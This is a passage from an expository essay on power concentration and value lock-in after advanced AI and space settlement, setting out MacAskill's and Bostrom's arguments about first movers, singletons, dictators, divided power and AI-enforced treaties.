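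MacAskill thinks a star system might be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely. Size would matter less than in the solar system, because a country that launched probes a day before its rivals, at the same speed and to the same stars, would reach each star a day before them. Followers could still win by building faster probes. A probe that leaves a year late but travels at 99 percent of the speed of light will pass one travelling at 90 percent after about ten light years, and only about a dozen stars are closer. A leader might therefore do better to improve its probes before launching them.

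The leader would also find it hard to govern what it claimed. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Distant settlements would have to make their own decisions, and they would stay loyal only if their AI systems kept the same goals without supervision. The first country to expand might determine these settlements' values but be unable to rule them.

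### What a permanent ruler could do

Bostrom saw large benefits in a singleton. With no independent armed rivals, it could end wars and arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for space. It could also stop anyone from developing a weapon that might kill everybody. But if the singleton turned out badly, nobody outside it could correct it.

MacAskill is especially worried about rule by one person. He thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative and callous than average, and so more likely to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator would also never need to listen to people who disagreed, which makes moral progress less likely. His view of dictators' character is a judgement about who usually seeks power, and a different route to world dominance might put an elected government or a cautious committee in charge.

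A single set of values would also leave no room for what MacAskill calls gains from trade among moral views. Suppose one group cares mostly about preserving nature on Earth and another about settling other galaxies. If both have some power, they can make a bargain that gives each nearly everything it wants. A ruler who cared only about other galaxies might see no reason to preserve the Earth.

Some people conclude that the leader's character matters more than the size of its lead. Once a country can dominate everyone else, whether it tolerates criticism and is willing to give up power matters much more to them than whether it got there with a lead of six months or six years. MacAskill thinks the long-term future might depend on whether the United States or China became dominant. He suggests that the American founders could have a lasting influence if a victorious United States built their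 liberal ideas into AI-enforced institutions.

Nobody can reliably judge how a government would behave with power that no government has ever had. Elected leaders also change, so the people who win control may not be the ones who later use it. Each side in a race can believe it has the better character, which gives each a reason to go faster. These are reasons to limit the leader's power, whoever the leader is.

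Dividing power would not by itself make cruelty less common. Suppose any government has a 10 percent chance of becoming cruel. With one world government, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone suffers under it. With ten equally large and independent governments, the average number of victims is the same, but the chance that all ten are cruel falls to one in ten billion, while the chance that at least one is cruel rises to about 65 percent. Division helps most if people can leave a cruel state or if its neighbours can put pressure on it. But if every state could defend itself perfectly, a cruel one would be as safe from interference as the others.

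Divided power could also mean more wars and arms races, which a singleton would prevent. Like Rendall and colleagues, MacAskill suggests that AI systems could enforce treaties between countries. This would provide some of a singleton's benefits without putting one government in charge, but checking the AI systems would require much better methods for understanding their goals.

During rapid technological change, governments may have good reasons to seek some of the powers that make lock-in possible. If small groups could build biological weapons, widespread surveillance might prevent a catastrophe. The same surveillance would help those in charge stay in power. A government could promise to give up such powers after ten years, but if nobody outside it could enforce the promise, it could use that time to make sure it never had to give them up.
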